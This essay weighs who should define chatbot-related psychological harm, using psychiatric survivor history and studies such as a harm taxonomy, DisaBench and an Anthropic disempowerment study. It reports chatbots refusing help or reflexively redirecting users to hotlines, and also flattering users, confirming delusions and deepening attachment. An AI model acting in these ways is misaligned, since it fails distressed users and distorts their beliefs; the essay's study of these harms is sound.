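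JCOTS also recommends that legislators "engage affected communities" and allow for users' choices. Yet it says that "parents, educators, and clinicians have raised alarms based on their lived experiences", without mentioning users in that sentence. Parents do have first-hand knowledge of losing a child, but in the consumer/survivor movement, the phrase "lived experience" gave authority to people whom relatives and professionals had previously spoken for. JCOTS applies the phrase to relatives and professionals.

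### Who can speak for an adult user

Parents have a strong claim to speak about their children. A 14-year-old can describe a chatbot but cannot be expected to lobby a legislature, and someone who has died cannot testify. A parent is also often the only person who has both the chat logs and a reason to make them public.

Relatives of adults have a weaker claim, though they may notice a delusion long before the person does. When Brisson's relative stopped eating and sleeping, his family could see a danger that he apparently could not. Someone in that state may later be grateful that others acted. This justifies intervening in an emergency, but it does not justify letting relatives define healthy chatbot use for people who are well.

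In mental health politics, relatives and former patients often wanted different things. American families founded the National Alliance for the Mentally Ill in 1979 to campaign for research and better services. The alliance accepted court-ordered outpatient treatment as a last resort, while the national survivors' organization opposed it. In 1999 New York passed Kendra's Law, which lets courts order some people with mental illness to accept outpatient treatment. It was named after Kendra Webdale, whom a man with schizophrenia pushed in front of a subway train, and her family campaigned for it. Legislators found the family's loss persuasive, but the law applied to patients, many of whom had never harmed anyone.

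The same conflict could arise over chatbots. Of the 185 people in the Human Line Project's reports, 16 had been admitted to hospital involuntarily, eight in each group of reports. A mother might think the admission saved her son's life, while he might regard it as a second injury. Under a rule like the one in the Chinese draft, Ruth's family could get a call because she mentioned suicide to a chatbot. If she feared the call would lead to a forced admission, she might stop telling anyone about such thoughts.

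Relatives who contact the Human Line Project are almost always describing adults, most of whom are still alive and could give their own account. Only one of the 90 reports from relatives and others concerned someone under 18, while 12 of the 95 users who reported their own experience were minors.

Legislators could follow the support group's example and hear users and relatives separately before bringing them together. Daniel's mother might say that a chatbot took her son away from his friends, and Daniel might reply that his friends had already gone. A committee that heard both would at least know to find out whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first before writing a rule about isolation. It would also have to look beyond the Human Line Project for witnesses, because the group's screening excludes users who say they were never harmed.

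## Risk definitions built with people who have lived experience

A few research teams have asked adults how chatbots affected them and built definitions of harm from the answers. Their work is the closest AI counterpart to VOICE, the ward questionnaire that service user researchers in London created with former inpatients. In most of these projects, though, people with lived experience described the harm but did not decide what to call it.

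### A list of harms from 290 accounts

Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, set out to list the psychological risks of chatbots, starting from users' own accounts. Between July and September 2024 they surveyed 283 adults, nearly all of them through UserTesting, a website that companies use to get feedback on products. Respondents had to live in the United States, have had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot, and regard themselves as having lived experience in mental health. The survey defined lived experience as having had symptoms, however mild, that required some kind of help, such as medication, counseling or peer support.

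Each respondent could describe up to three experiences. The team discarded seven unusable accounts, leaving 290 from 279 people. About 70 percent of these involved ChatGPT. In just over half, the person said the experience had interfered with daily life, and in 8 percent the effects lasted more than six months. These figures describe only people who had already been harmed.

Respondents first explained in their own words what they were doing, what the chatbot did and how it affected them. They then chose from lists of 15 chatbot behaviors and 12 psychological impacts that the researchers had written, each with a space for "other". Two researchers drafted categories from about a quarter of the responses, four refined them, and the whole team agreed on a taxonomy with three parts:

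| Part | Categories | Groups, with the number of categories in each |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot did | 19 | Harmful or inappropriate content (7), manipulation and control (3), breaches of trust and safety (3), inappropriate delivery (6) |
| How it affected the person | 21 | Relationship with AI (5), behavior (4), negative emotions (5), identity and self-perception (4), psychological safety (2), existing mental health conditions (1) |
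| The person's context | 15 | Background and circumstances (5), psychological context (5), purpose and setting of use (5) |

The third part is there because the same reply can affect people differently. Advice to see a therapist may help someone with good insurance, but one respondent who could not afford therapy considered that advice one of the chatbot's failings.

OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance covers people becoming too attached to chatbots. This taxonomy also includes attachment and over-reliance, but many of its categories describe chatbots that seemed cold, for example by refusing to help, giving robotic answers or missing how upset someone was. One respondent with suicidal thoughts described "going to a robot for help, and the robot couldn't even help me". A company that tested only for excessive attachment would miss this complaint.

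### How one account became a category

One respondent, P36, asked a chatbot for help with alcohol abuse while going through withdrawal. It was night, which was a trigger for P36's drinking. The chatbot directed P36 to a suicide hotline. P36 felt unrecognized and alienated, and foolish for having used the service.

The researchers used the time of night and the withdrawal in this account as an example of "environment", one of the 15 contexts. They used P36's reaction as an example of "loss of individuality", which they define as a sense that the AI does not recognize or value someone's particular characteristics and needs. They also combined several responses into a fictional story about a woman called Jane in almost the same situation. In that story, they classify the chatbot's behavior as "denial of service" and the impact, again, as loss of individuality.

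The category records a problem that a simple safety test could miss, since this reply would pass if the test checked only whether a chatbot offers a crisis number to someone in distress. But the category leaves out another possible problem, which a clinician could add to P36's account of how the reply felt. Severe alcohol withdrawal can be dangerous, so the clinician might object that P36 needed medical advice and got the wrong hotline.

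The survey's lists already included "loss of individuality" and "denial of service", so P36 may not have given the researchers a new idea. Respondents probably had more influence on categories missing from those lists, such as "emotional insensitivity" and "existential crisis".

The researchers also changed some of the words. The survey offered "gaslighting" as a behavior, but the final taxonomy puts making users doubt their own perceptions under "persuasive behavior". One respondent heard noises at home and stopped trusting their senses after the chatbot suggested a link to their past schizophrenia. This resembles epistemic injustice, since the chatbot cast doubt on what the person had heard because of their diagnosis, and "persuasive" seems a mild word for it.

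### Who had the final word

Seven people with lived experience reviewed the taxonomy in three one-hour online workshops between August and October 2024. They belonged to an existing advisory board on technology and mental health, whose members represented communities of several thousand people. In the first session they commented on the draft and suggested missing concepts, and the researchers then revised the draft. In the second they commented again and chose the risks that mattered most. In the third they worked through a branching story about a man called Alex, marking what the chatbot should never do and what it or Alex could do differently.

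The workshop members had real influence, but four of the researchers decided what to change, which puts the members on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The survey respondents were one rung lower, at consultation. The VOICE focus groups had met a second time to check the researchers' interpretation of what they said, but the survey had no such step.

Seven of the paper's eleven authors worked at Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, and three more did the work as Microsoft interns. The eleventh, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, later joined OpenAI's well-being council. The authors were well placed to bring the taxonomy to people who build chatbots, but neither the paper nor Microsoft's page about it mentions any product or standard that has adopted it. Chandra and colleagues write that the way to fit their approach into existing design and testing "remains to be investigated".

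The workshops' advice would also have been hard to turn into a single rule. Members wanted chatbots to show compassion and ask questions before suggesting solutions, which might have helped P36. They also wanted chatbots to detect sensitive conversations and direct people to support they could get. One member thought only a model built and studied for mental health should discuss the subject, a restriction P36 might have experienced as another refusal.

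### A veto over categories

A later Microsoft project gave people with lived experience more power. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a test for chatbot replies that harm disabled people, including people with mental health conditions. More than 100 disabled people took part in five workshops, which drew on a network of disabled employees. Disabled contributors then helped refine the harm categories and held "effective veto power" over them. If they did not recognize a proposed harm as meaningful, the team left it out, even if it was easy to measure.

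The resulting twelve categories include replies that deepen a mental health spiral. In one test prompt, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. Supplying the list answers the question but makes the fear worse. Standard tools rarely detect such harms. Across all categories, OpenAI's moderation system flagged only 1 percent of the replies that the project's reviewers had judged harmful.

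On Arnstein's ladder, a veto over categories amounts to partnership. But contributors had less power over which replies counted as harmful. Two reviewers with lived experience of disability judged each of 525 replies and disagreed about 143. A fifth reviewer, an expert in testing AI with no lived experience of disability, settled these cases and called 86 safe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than reviewers whose own experience matched the category.

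A second reviewer with lived experience would not have removed the disagreement, though. The original reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a reply was pitying, and Kim and colleagues think this is because disabled people really do differ on what counts as pity.

At the other extreme, researchers can bring a finished list of harms to the people it concerns. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), participants wrote a wish list for chatbots, then saw a taxonomy of problem behaviors based on American Psychological Association guidance and published research. The researchers had consulted clinicians, AI safety researchers and other young adults about the taxonomy, but not the participants. Participants could use it to revise their wishes, but they had little say in which behaviors counted as problems.

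### What 17 people with depression valued

Chandra's survey covered only bad experiences, so it could not show what people would lose if companies made chatbots more cautious. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2025) also asked about benefits. They interviewed 17 Americans diagnosed with depression for about an hour each and had them try Zenny, a test chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Participants asked Zenny for help with tasks such as setting small goals, leaving the house or finding a new therapist. The researchers took these tasks from an earlier study in which people with depression described how they managed it.

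Most participants liked Zenny. One compared it to "having a peer support person in your pocket", and another felt safer from judgment than with a friend or therapist. But they criticized some of its advice, such as telling someone with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain, to stay active. Several participants wanted Zenny to ask about their lives before giving advice, but they worried about what companies would do with the answers. Some already disguised their questions to chatbots, for instance by asking about "depression coping skills" without saying they were depressed.

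The researchers grouped what participants cared about into five values: information, emotional support, personalization, privacy and help in a crisis. They matched each value with possible harms and ways to prevent them. For emotional support, they warned that people might rely too much on a chatbot and become isolated. Participants had said a chatbot could not replace people, but an hour with Zenny was too short to show whether anyone would come to depend on it. The warning is reasonable, but it rests mainly on the researchers' judgment and earlier literature.

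Yoo and colleagues were much less enthusiastic than their participants and hesitated to endorse the technology. The lead author has chronic mental health conditions and volunteers for the National Alliance on Mental Illness, the families' organization, so this was not simply a split between professionals and patients. According to the paper, the team's commitment to people with lived experience made it more cautious about AI. Including one person with lived experience on a research team therefore does not guarantee that the team will share its participants' views. The participants were on the consultation rung, since they answered questions and the researchers drew the conclusions.

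### When overreliance reflects missing care

People who already depend on chatbots can describe what a single session cannot show. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a six-month study by the research institute Data & Society, covered 18 adults in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week for emotional support. All 18 gave an initial interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview.

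Most participants began using a chatbot for work or study and gradually moved on to personal matters. Some had lost their therapist when they changed jobs or moved, and some could not afford one. Others did not want to burden their friends. One participant wished they had a person to talk to instead.

Vecchione and colleagues conclude that apparent overreliance may reflect a lack of other care. Suppose Maria loses her health insurance and, with it, her therapist. She starts talking to ChatGPT for two hours every night. Her record of use might look just like that of Daniel, who has stopped answering his friends' calls but could still call them back. If OpenAI limited Maria's conversations, she would lose support and get nothing better in its place. To judge whether someone relies on a chatbot too much, we need to know what support they would have without it.

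People start using chatbots because they lack care, but that doesn't mean the chatbots are good for them. One participant said the chatbot's constant questions made a spiral worse, and that a later conversation with a human therapist resolved it. Another, who had built a romantic companion, noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" after cutting back and called it an addiction. Vecchione and colleagues argue that flattery and prompts to keep talking deepen people's reliance. Participants' accounts fit this, but the study had 18 volunteers and no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the design from that of loneliness. It also excluded people in acute distress, who may have the most to gain or lose.

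These findings raise a problem for laws that rely on warnings. New York requires companies to remind users that a companion is not human, but the participants already knew this. Vecchione and colleagues argue that the participants lacked alternatives, not information. Their own proposals, that chatbots scale back long or repetitive conversations and hand seriously distressed people over to other help, have a similar weakness. For Maria, the first measure could remove her only support, and the second would work only if somebody were available to take over.

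The participants supplied the evidence and the researchers interpreted it, so this too was consultation. But some participants had already changed their chatbots on their own, by writing standing instructions against "glazing" (slang for flattery) or asking the chatbot to argue with them. Vecchione and colleagues point out that such corrections are hardest to keep up during distress, when people need them most.

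### Plans written when well

One answer is to write the instructions before the distress begins, as Sascha Altman DuBrul proposes in The Ideas Letter's *The Machine Will Never Say I'm Losing You*. DuBrul is a therapist who once lectured psychiatric residents at Bellevue Hospital in New York and returned two weeks later as a patient, in handcuffs. DuBrul also co-founded the Icarus Project, a radical mental health network that, from 2002, brought together people who heard voices or had other extreme experiences and did not want medicine to be the only explanation.

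Its members developed T-MAPs (Transformative Mutual Aid Practices). Someone writes a T-MAP when they are well and gives it to people they trust. It describes what they are like at their best, what makes them unwell, their early warning signs and who can help. DuBrul is building Ariadne, an AI tool that would store the plan and talk it through with its owner at any hour, which a paper plan can't do. It would run on the person's own computer, and the community using it would decide what it will and won't do.

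Similarly, Morrin and colleagues at King's College London propose "digital advance statements" for people at risk of psychosis, along with personal instructions for the chatbot, regular check-ins and safeguards for when things get worse. In DuBrul's description, the person sets out in advance what support they need and what limits the chatbot should observe. Morrin and colleagues want service users and clinicians to design these tools together and researchers to test them.

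DuBrul objects that this is a clinical instrument, designed from the top down with survivors' input, whereas survivors created T-MAPs because they saw the system of care as part of the problem. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since the King's researchers have links to a Lived Experience Advisory Board and patients already help write joint crisis plans within mental health services. The main difference is who can act on the plan.

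Suppose Ruth writes instructions for a chatbot. When she says her voices are frightening her, it should ask whether she has slept and suggest calling her sister. With a digital advance statement, her clinicians might help her write these instructions and agree on when the chatbot should alert someone. With Ariadne, Ruth could leave clinicians out and might then be more honest, especially if she fears a forced admission. A tool on her own computer would also ease the privacy worries of Yoo's participants. But if Ruth were in danger and ignored the tool's suggestions, perhaps nobody else would know.

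Both kinds of plan also need a rule in case Ruth later tells the chatbot to ignore what she wrote. If it obeys, the plan fails when she most needs it, but refusing overrides her present wishes in favor of her earlier ones. Survivors who value self-determination could reasonably disagree about which wishes should prevail, but Ruth could at least decide for herself in advance.

A woman with a schizophrenia diagnosis told DuBrul that ChatGPT was the first listener to make her feel truly heard, because it followed her thoughts without requiring them to make sense. DuBrul could not dismiss this, but feared that being listened to this way might draw her away from people who love her. Yet DuBrul also recommends language models partly because they stay within a person's own way of seeing things. Ariadne is meant to prevent this withdrawal by leading people back to the friends named in their plans,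 but nobody has yet shown that it would.

If Ariadne works as DuBrul intends, its users will control the tool and its rules, which would put them at the top of Arnstein's ladder. Digital advance statements could reach the partnership rung if service users share decisions with clinicians instead of just advising them. But neither would require a company like OpenAI to follow anyone's plan.

DuBrul admits that community-controlled technology usually either stays too small to reach many people or grows and gets absorbed by the system it opposed. Institutions co-opted the Icarus Project by taking up its language and dropping its politics. The project also depended on unpaid emotional work, which DuBrul says cannot sustain a movement. DuBrul still thinks such projects are worth building because they preserve knowledge that larger systems ignore. That may be enough for the people who use Ariadne,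 but OpenAI's definition of a healthy attachment will still apply to everyone who stays with ChatGPT.

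## Where the precedent holds and where it fails

Judged by who did the defining and who could enforce the result, the seven cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who convened it | Who was heard | What they defined | Who could enforce it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US definition of recovery | State agencies, then SAMHSA | Consumers, officials and professionals | The word, and part of one measure | Public funders, but not over courts or clinicians | Recovery became federal policy, and forced treatment continued |
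| English recovery measures | Service user researchers for VOICE, a research team for the QPR | Inpatients and people with psychosis | Two measures | NHS managers | Managers could ignore the scores, and critics say authorities used "recovery" to justify cuts |
| ECT and antidepressant withdrawal | NICE, and patients who campaigned or did research | Patients, patient groups and psychiatrists | The word "withdrawal" and, for ECT, a consequence | NICE, through its guidance to the NHS | NICE restricted ECT in 2003, relaxed the limits in 2009 and changed its withdrawal advice in 2019 |
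| OpenAI's emotional reliance | OpenAI | Clinicians and invited experts | Word, measure, threshold and consequence | OpenAI | ChatGPT's replies changed within months |
| Keep4o | Users | People who wanted GPT-4o back | A rival account of the harm | Only OpenAI | OpenAI restored the model, then retired it six months later |
| Harmed users, families and new laws | A support group and legislators | Parents and professionals in public, adult users mostly in private | The word "spiral" and, in law, time limits and company duties | Courts and governments | Two companies agreed to settle lawsuits, and 16 state bills became law in 2026 |
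| Definitions built with lived experience | Researchers, many of them at Microsoft | Adults with lived experience | Categories of harm, and one test | Nobody | Researchers published lists and tests that no company has to use |

The ECT case is the only one in which patients clearly changed what professionals could do, partly because their evidence reached NICE. None of the four AI cases involved an organization like NICE.

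### What users notice that tests miss

The precedent carries over most easily to the discovery of harms. Psychiatric patients described harms that existing measures left out, such as lost memories of their own lives, and chatbot users can do the same. In *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026), published by the British mental health charity Mind, Lily Shervington describes using AI with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Shervington objects to "the constant question-asking in return", which feeds the cycle of OCD and traps the person in further loops of thought.

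OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who prefers AI to people ends with such a question. A clinician might rate the question as good listening, and an automated test for warmth and a mention of friends would pass it. Shervington's account suggests a better test, in which people with OCD receive replies with and without a closing question and report which ones set off more checking and worry. Without that account, researchers might not think to test for this reaction, but one person's account cannot show how many others would react the same way.

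Mind also reports that its safeguarding team received no concerns about AI before 2026, and that nearly 10 percent of the concerns it has received since January involved AI. The harm may be growing, or callers and staff may have learned to recognize it.

### When disbelief is an injustice

Someone who dismisses a first-hand account may lose evidence and also wrong the speaker as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named this wrong epistemic injustice and distinguished two kinds, according to *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*.

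Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice against that person's group. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) repeats Fricker's example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and, because of racial prejudice, does not believe that the driver owns the car. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts and prejudice keeps it from developing them. Patients who had months of antidepressant withdrawal were arguably in this position while official guidance allowed only two explanations for their symptoms, a week of mild withdrawal or a relapse.

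Crichton and colleagues argue that psychiatric patients are especially likely to be disbelieved. Medical training teaches doctors to trust scans and blood tests more than patients' reports, but psychiatry has almost no such tests, so a patient can rarely point to a result that confirms their account. When Crichton was a medical student in Munich, a young man on an acute ward said he was related to the Soviet leader. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion, and therefore as evidence of psychosis, but it later turned out to be true.

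Patients learn from such reactions, and some hide psychotic symptoms because disclosure could lead to detention and forced medication. If they disclose the symptoms anyway, a psychiatrist may conclude that they are too ill to hide them. *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences*, a plan for a research review, includes the philosopher Kristie Dotson's related idea of "testimonial smothering", in which speakers cut short their testimony because they expect the audience not to take it in properly.

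Professional standing does not always protect people from having their testimony discounted. *The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts* describes how Richard Lakeman, a mental health professional, had reactions to a psychotropic drug during a period of distress. He reported that colleagues took his testimony about these reactions less seriously than they had taken his word before. This is one person's account, but it compares how the same colleagues treated him at two times.

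Crichton and colleagues propose that doctors accept what patients say about their own desires and beliefs unless there is good reason not to. This rule would cover a user's statement that a rerouted conversation felt like rejection, but not the claim that ChatGPT caused a psychosis, which other people can investigate.

Most chatbot users have no psychiatric diagnosis, so they may face a different prejudice than psychiatric survivors do. A critic who decides that Keep4o users are unreliable simply because they love a chatbot is discounting them for belonging to a group. But it is not unjust for OpenAI to doubt a user's complaint because the transcript contradicts it, since the transcript is evidence about that particular complaint.

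The concept of epistemic injustice also supports only part of what affected users might want. It supports their claim to be believed, but a company could believe everything its users say and still change nothing. Anyone arguing that users should have a vote has to show that users have a stake in the decision as well as relevant knowledge.

### One person's goal and everyone's rule

Ruth, who hears voices but has a job and friends, can say that she has recovered without changing the standard for anyone else. A definition of harm cannot be personal in this way. If a legislature forbade chatbots to express affection because some users had become isolated, the rule would also apply to the forum member whose AI companion left them more energy for human friends. People have authority over their own recovery because it concerns their own lives, but this does not entitle one group of users to define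 harm for all the others.

But some survivors who testified about ECT wanted a rule that would apply to every patient. Authority over their own lives was not enough to justify such a rule, so they had to support it with evidence that other people could examine. The patient who sided with the Royal College of Psychiatrists had the same right to be heard and lost the argument. The ECT dispute is therefore a better model for a harm standard than the dispute over recovery, because it supports affected users' claim to take part in the decision but not to make it alone.

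A general rule can also refer to each person's own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Someone who follows a chatbot's directions and forgets how to read a map is not disempowered, unless reading maps matters to how they want to live. Someone who sends a breakup message that a chatbot wrote and then feels that the words were not theirs is probably disempowered.

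This resembles personal recovery, because two people could have the same conversation and only one be worse off. In practice, though, a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly had to measure the potential for disempowerment instead. A company would have the same difficulty. Some rules, such as a ban on encouraging suicide, therefore have to be the same for everyone, while adults could choose how affectionate a chatbot is or how often it suggests calling a friend.

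### Compelled patients and paying customers

Psychiatric survivors needed a voice partly because they could not always leave treatment, whereas chatbot users can quit. A company that loses enough customers has a reason to change.

It is harder to stop using a chatbot when no other support is available. In a survey for Mind of people who had used chatbots to support their mental health in the past year, 60 percent said they had done so instead of using formal support such as talking therapy. Of that group, 31 percent preferred AI, and 18 percent could not get formal support. Maria, who lost her therapist when she lost her insurance, is in the same position as the 18 percent. She can stop using ChatGPT, but she has no other support to replace it.

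A chatbot conversation could also lead to compulsion. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) is a background paper for a workshop held by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies and civil society groups. People consulted for the paper, including some with lived experience, said that emergency intervention could be fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hospital stay. If a company started sending emergency services to its users, those users would have much the same interest in the rules on intervention as psychiatric patients do.

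They would also have fewer protections. As Saltz and Leibowicz point out, clinicians accept a duty of care and work within enforceable legal limits on when and how they can act. A chatbot accepts no such duty, so being a customer is not always safer.

The difference in legal power also weakens the precedent. American consumers gained seats on advisory bodies because Congress required them as a condition of public money, but OpenAI does not need mental health grants to run ChatGPT. Unless legislators write participation into law, affected users depend on a company's goodwill, on bad publicity or on a lawsuit. The Partnership on AI workshop did not initially focus on enforcement or liability, although its organizers hoped to lay the groundwork for accountability.

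### Preferences the product may have shaped

If a chatbot's flattery has shaped what its users want, asking them what they want could simply reproduce the problem.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from the Anthropic disempowerment study, in which Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the exchange could distort the user's view of reality, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to hand over decisions that depended on their values. No researcher read users' conversations without permission.

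Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In such a conversation, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was plotting against them. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent, they seemed to have acted against their values.

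The researchers also examined how users rated such exchanges, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values. Many of these users said they regretted it, typically in remarks like "I should have listened to my own intuition."

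These results do not prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Each rating also covered the whole conversation, so people in trouble may have been grateful for the helpful parts. The model's classifications are approximate too. Over 95 percent fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "mild" and "moderate" count as agreement. Still, a company that trained its chatbot to maximize thumbs-up ratings could not count on users to mark down the worst exchanges.

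An experiment shows how appeal and attachment can change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to very warm. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly, so that participants could not undo the change by asking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, and participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

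Participants at first rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder models more. But participants with the warmer models were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month, and this sadness grew from week to week while their sense of being understood declined. Four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

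So people's answers depend on when researchers ask. A user who rates a warm chatbot after one conversation will probably like it less a month later than they did at first. The effects were modest, and the participants were talking to a model assigned for the study rather than a companion they had chosen and named. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

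None of this justifies leaving users out. ECT patients gave more favorable answers when their own doctor asked them in the hospital, so researchers had other people ask them later, at home. Researchers studying chatbots could ask users after one week, after six months and after a few weeks' break, and also question people who have quit. The remarks about regret show that some users recognize a harm once they see its results.

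Anyone who discounts testimony because the speaker may have been influenced should apply that standard to every speaker. If a user's testimony is suspect because they are fond of a chatbot, then a company's testimony is suspect because it earns money from that fondness. It would also be inconsistent to trust users' complaints about GPT-4o but dismiss their praise as a product of its influence.

### Users who disagree and have no representative

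If OpenAI invited chatbot users to send a delegate, no organization could choose one. Keep4o supporters want warmer models, members of r/ChatbotAddiction want to stop using chatbots, and the Human Line Project screens out people who deny that they were harmed. Most users belong to none of these groups.

The consumer/survivor movement was divided and unrepresentative too, and disagreement continued among survivors who became researchers. *Critical qualitative research on 'madness'* (Rose, Cresswell and Kitanaka, 2021) describes EURIKHA, a project to map what people labeled "mad" know about their own distress. Its researchers, all of whom had used mental health services, had planned a global study, but disagreements within the team, particularly over race and the Global South, made a single background paper unworkable. The paper instead covers 48 interviews in wealthier countries and openly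 explains the change.

Rose and colleagues looked for people who were producing new knowledge, starting with those they knew or who were well known, rather than seeking a representative sample. That is a sensible way to find ideas, but it would be a poor way to measure how many people share them or to decide which ones should bind everybody. Affected users therefore need different kinds of representation for different purposes. A single good witness can reveal a harm, but researchers need a random sample to estimate how common it is. The people who vote on a rule should include those it would restrict as well as those it would protect.

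Two current projects bring in people with lived experience without waiting for a single organization to represent them. Mind's *Mental Health in the Age of AI commission* has a ten-member board, including one person it describes as a lived experience researcher. It invited evidence from the public between August and November 2026, and plans an interim report in January 2027, a second call for evidence and a final report in July. A People's Assembly on AI and mental health will follow. Its members can respond to the commission's recommendations but may have little chance to shape them, because the assembly comes afterward.

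The Partnership on AI's project began with a smaller group. More than 50 people attended its two-day workshop at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026, including staff of AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm. Partnership on AI's *AI & Human Connection* says that the resulting guidance will appear in versions from late 2026, with public input before a final version in 2027. The workshop's participants will already have influenced the draft that the public comments on. A small group also drafted first in Austin, but it then sent researchers to hear from people outside its own circle before anyone wrote the measure.

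### Testimony during and after a delusion

Some people cannot recognize the harm while it is happening. In the Anthropic study, most users who had clearly adopted a distorted belief expressed continued belief rather than regret. If ChatGPT has persuaded someone that they are a prophet, they may describe the conversations as the best thing that ever happened to them, and it would be reckless to let that description settle whether they were harmed.

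Psychiatrists have long told patients that they are too ill to know they are ill. Once a doctor believes this about a patient, the patient's disagreement seems to confirm it. *Antipsychotic Discontinuation through the Lens of Epistemic Injustice* acknowledges that delusions can make testimony unreliable, and explains that doubting a patient's testimony is an injustice only when the doubt is unjustified. The difficulty is telling whether a doctor's doubt is justified or comes from prejudice.

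Crichton and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal distinguished religious belief from delusion. The police had contacted mental health services about a former nun whose house showed smoke damage but no fire damage. She said she had burned incense for years to drive away evil spirits, and a psychiatric hospital detained her. During a week on the ward she did not try to start a fire or show any sign of psychosis. The tribunal concluded that her beliefs were compatible with her religion and ended the detention. It looked for evidence beyond the unusual belief itself, and someone would need to do the same before deciding that a user's spiritual conversations with a chatbot are delusional.

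Doubting one of a person's beliefs doesn't require doubting everything they say. Suppose Daniel becomes convinced that he and ChatGPT have found a new law of physics. A physicist can judge the law better than Daniel can, but Daniel may still be able to say when he last slept and whether the chatbot told him not to trust his sister. Similarly, the inpatients who tested VOICE could describe their ward consistently.

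If Daniel later gives up the belief, he can add things that no observer could have known, such as what made the idea convincing, why he kept it from his friends and what first made him doubt it. He could also check his memory against the chat log, a record that most people recovering from psychosis lack. The log would show what the chatbot wrote and when, but his testimony would still be the main evidence of what he was thinking.

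Testimony given afterwards has its own bias. Daniel might have picked up his support group's way of telling such stories, or he might blame ChatGPT more because he is suing OpenAI. If investigators hear only from people who now accept that they were deluded, they will also miss those who still disagree, some of whom may be right. The fairest approach is to record what people say at the time and afterwards, and to verify their accounts where possible.

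### Dividing the work for "emotional dependence"

The seven cases suggest a way to divide up the task of defining emotional dependence. The division below is an inference, and no one in those cases tried it.

| Task | Who should lead | What others should contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Name the experience | Current users, former users and people who were harmed | Clinicians explain which words imply a diagnosis |
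| Write the questions | Researchers who have been affected users, working with focus groups | Clinicians add risks that users may not notice, and statisticians test the answers |
| Estimate frequency | Researchers independent of the company | Companies help recruit a random sample, and users decide whether to share transcripts |
| Set the threshold | A panel with at least half its seats for affected users | Researchers report how many people each possible threshold would include |
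| Choose the remedy | Legislators for minimum duties, and adult users for everything optional | Clinicians write emergency rules, and companies explain what is feasible |

Users should lead in choosing the name because they know which distinct experiences it would group together. "Dependence" could describe being upset at losing a chatbot, being unable to stop using one, or having nobody else to talk to. They might decide these need three names. Clinicians should still be able to warn them if a word such as "addiction" would lead doctors or insurers to assume a disorder.

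The form might then ask whether someone has tried and failed to use the chatbot less, whether they have dropped people or duties they care about, and whom else they could talk to that evening. Ruth would report no problem on any of these. Daniel would report that he had dropped his friends, and Maria that she had nobody else to talk to.

Trained researchers should estimate how often psychological harm from AI occurs. Morrin and colleagues (2026) recommend recording what happens soon after a conversation, such as changes in certainty, sleep and the urge to continue. They also want people to be able to donate their transcripts and consent to having them linked to health outcomes. Donors would select themselves, so researchers would also need a random sample of users. AI companies should not do the counting alone. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* argues that companies'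 internal validation cannot replace independent oversight.

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 randomly chosen weekly users. Forty have dropped people or duties they care about, 30 have tried to cut down and failed, and 10 have done both. If either problem counts as emotional dependence, 60 people are dependent, or 6 percent. If a person must have both, the figure is 1 percent, which excludes Daniel, who has never tried to stop. The researchers can report both figures accurately, but choosing between them means deciding whose difficulties deserve a response.

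At present, whoever designs a study usually makes that choice. In the Anthropic study, "you understand me better than anyone" is an example of moderate attachment to an AI, and "I don't know who I am without you" is an example of severe attachment. A Keep4o supporter might accept the second label and reject the first. A panel could hear that objection before anyone published a rate. Its user members should include people content with their chatbots, people who were harmed and people a detector has wrongly flagged. Choosing some of them by lot from the survey's respondents would stop either the company or a campaign from filling every seat.

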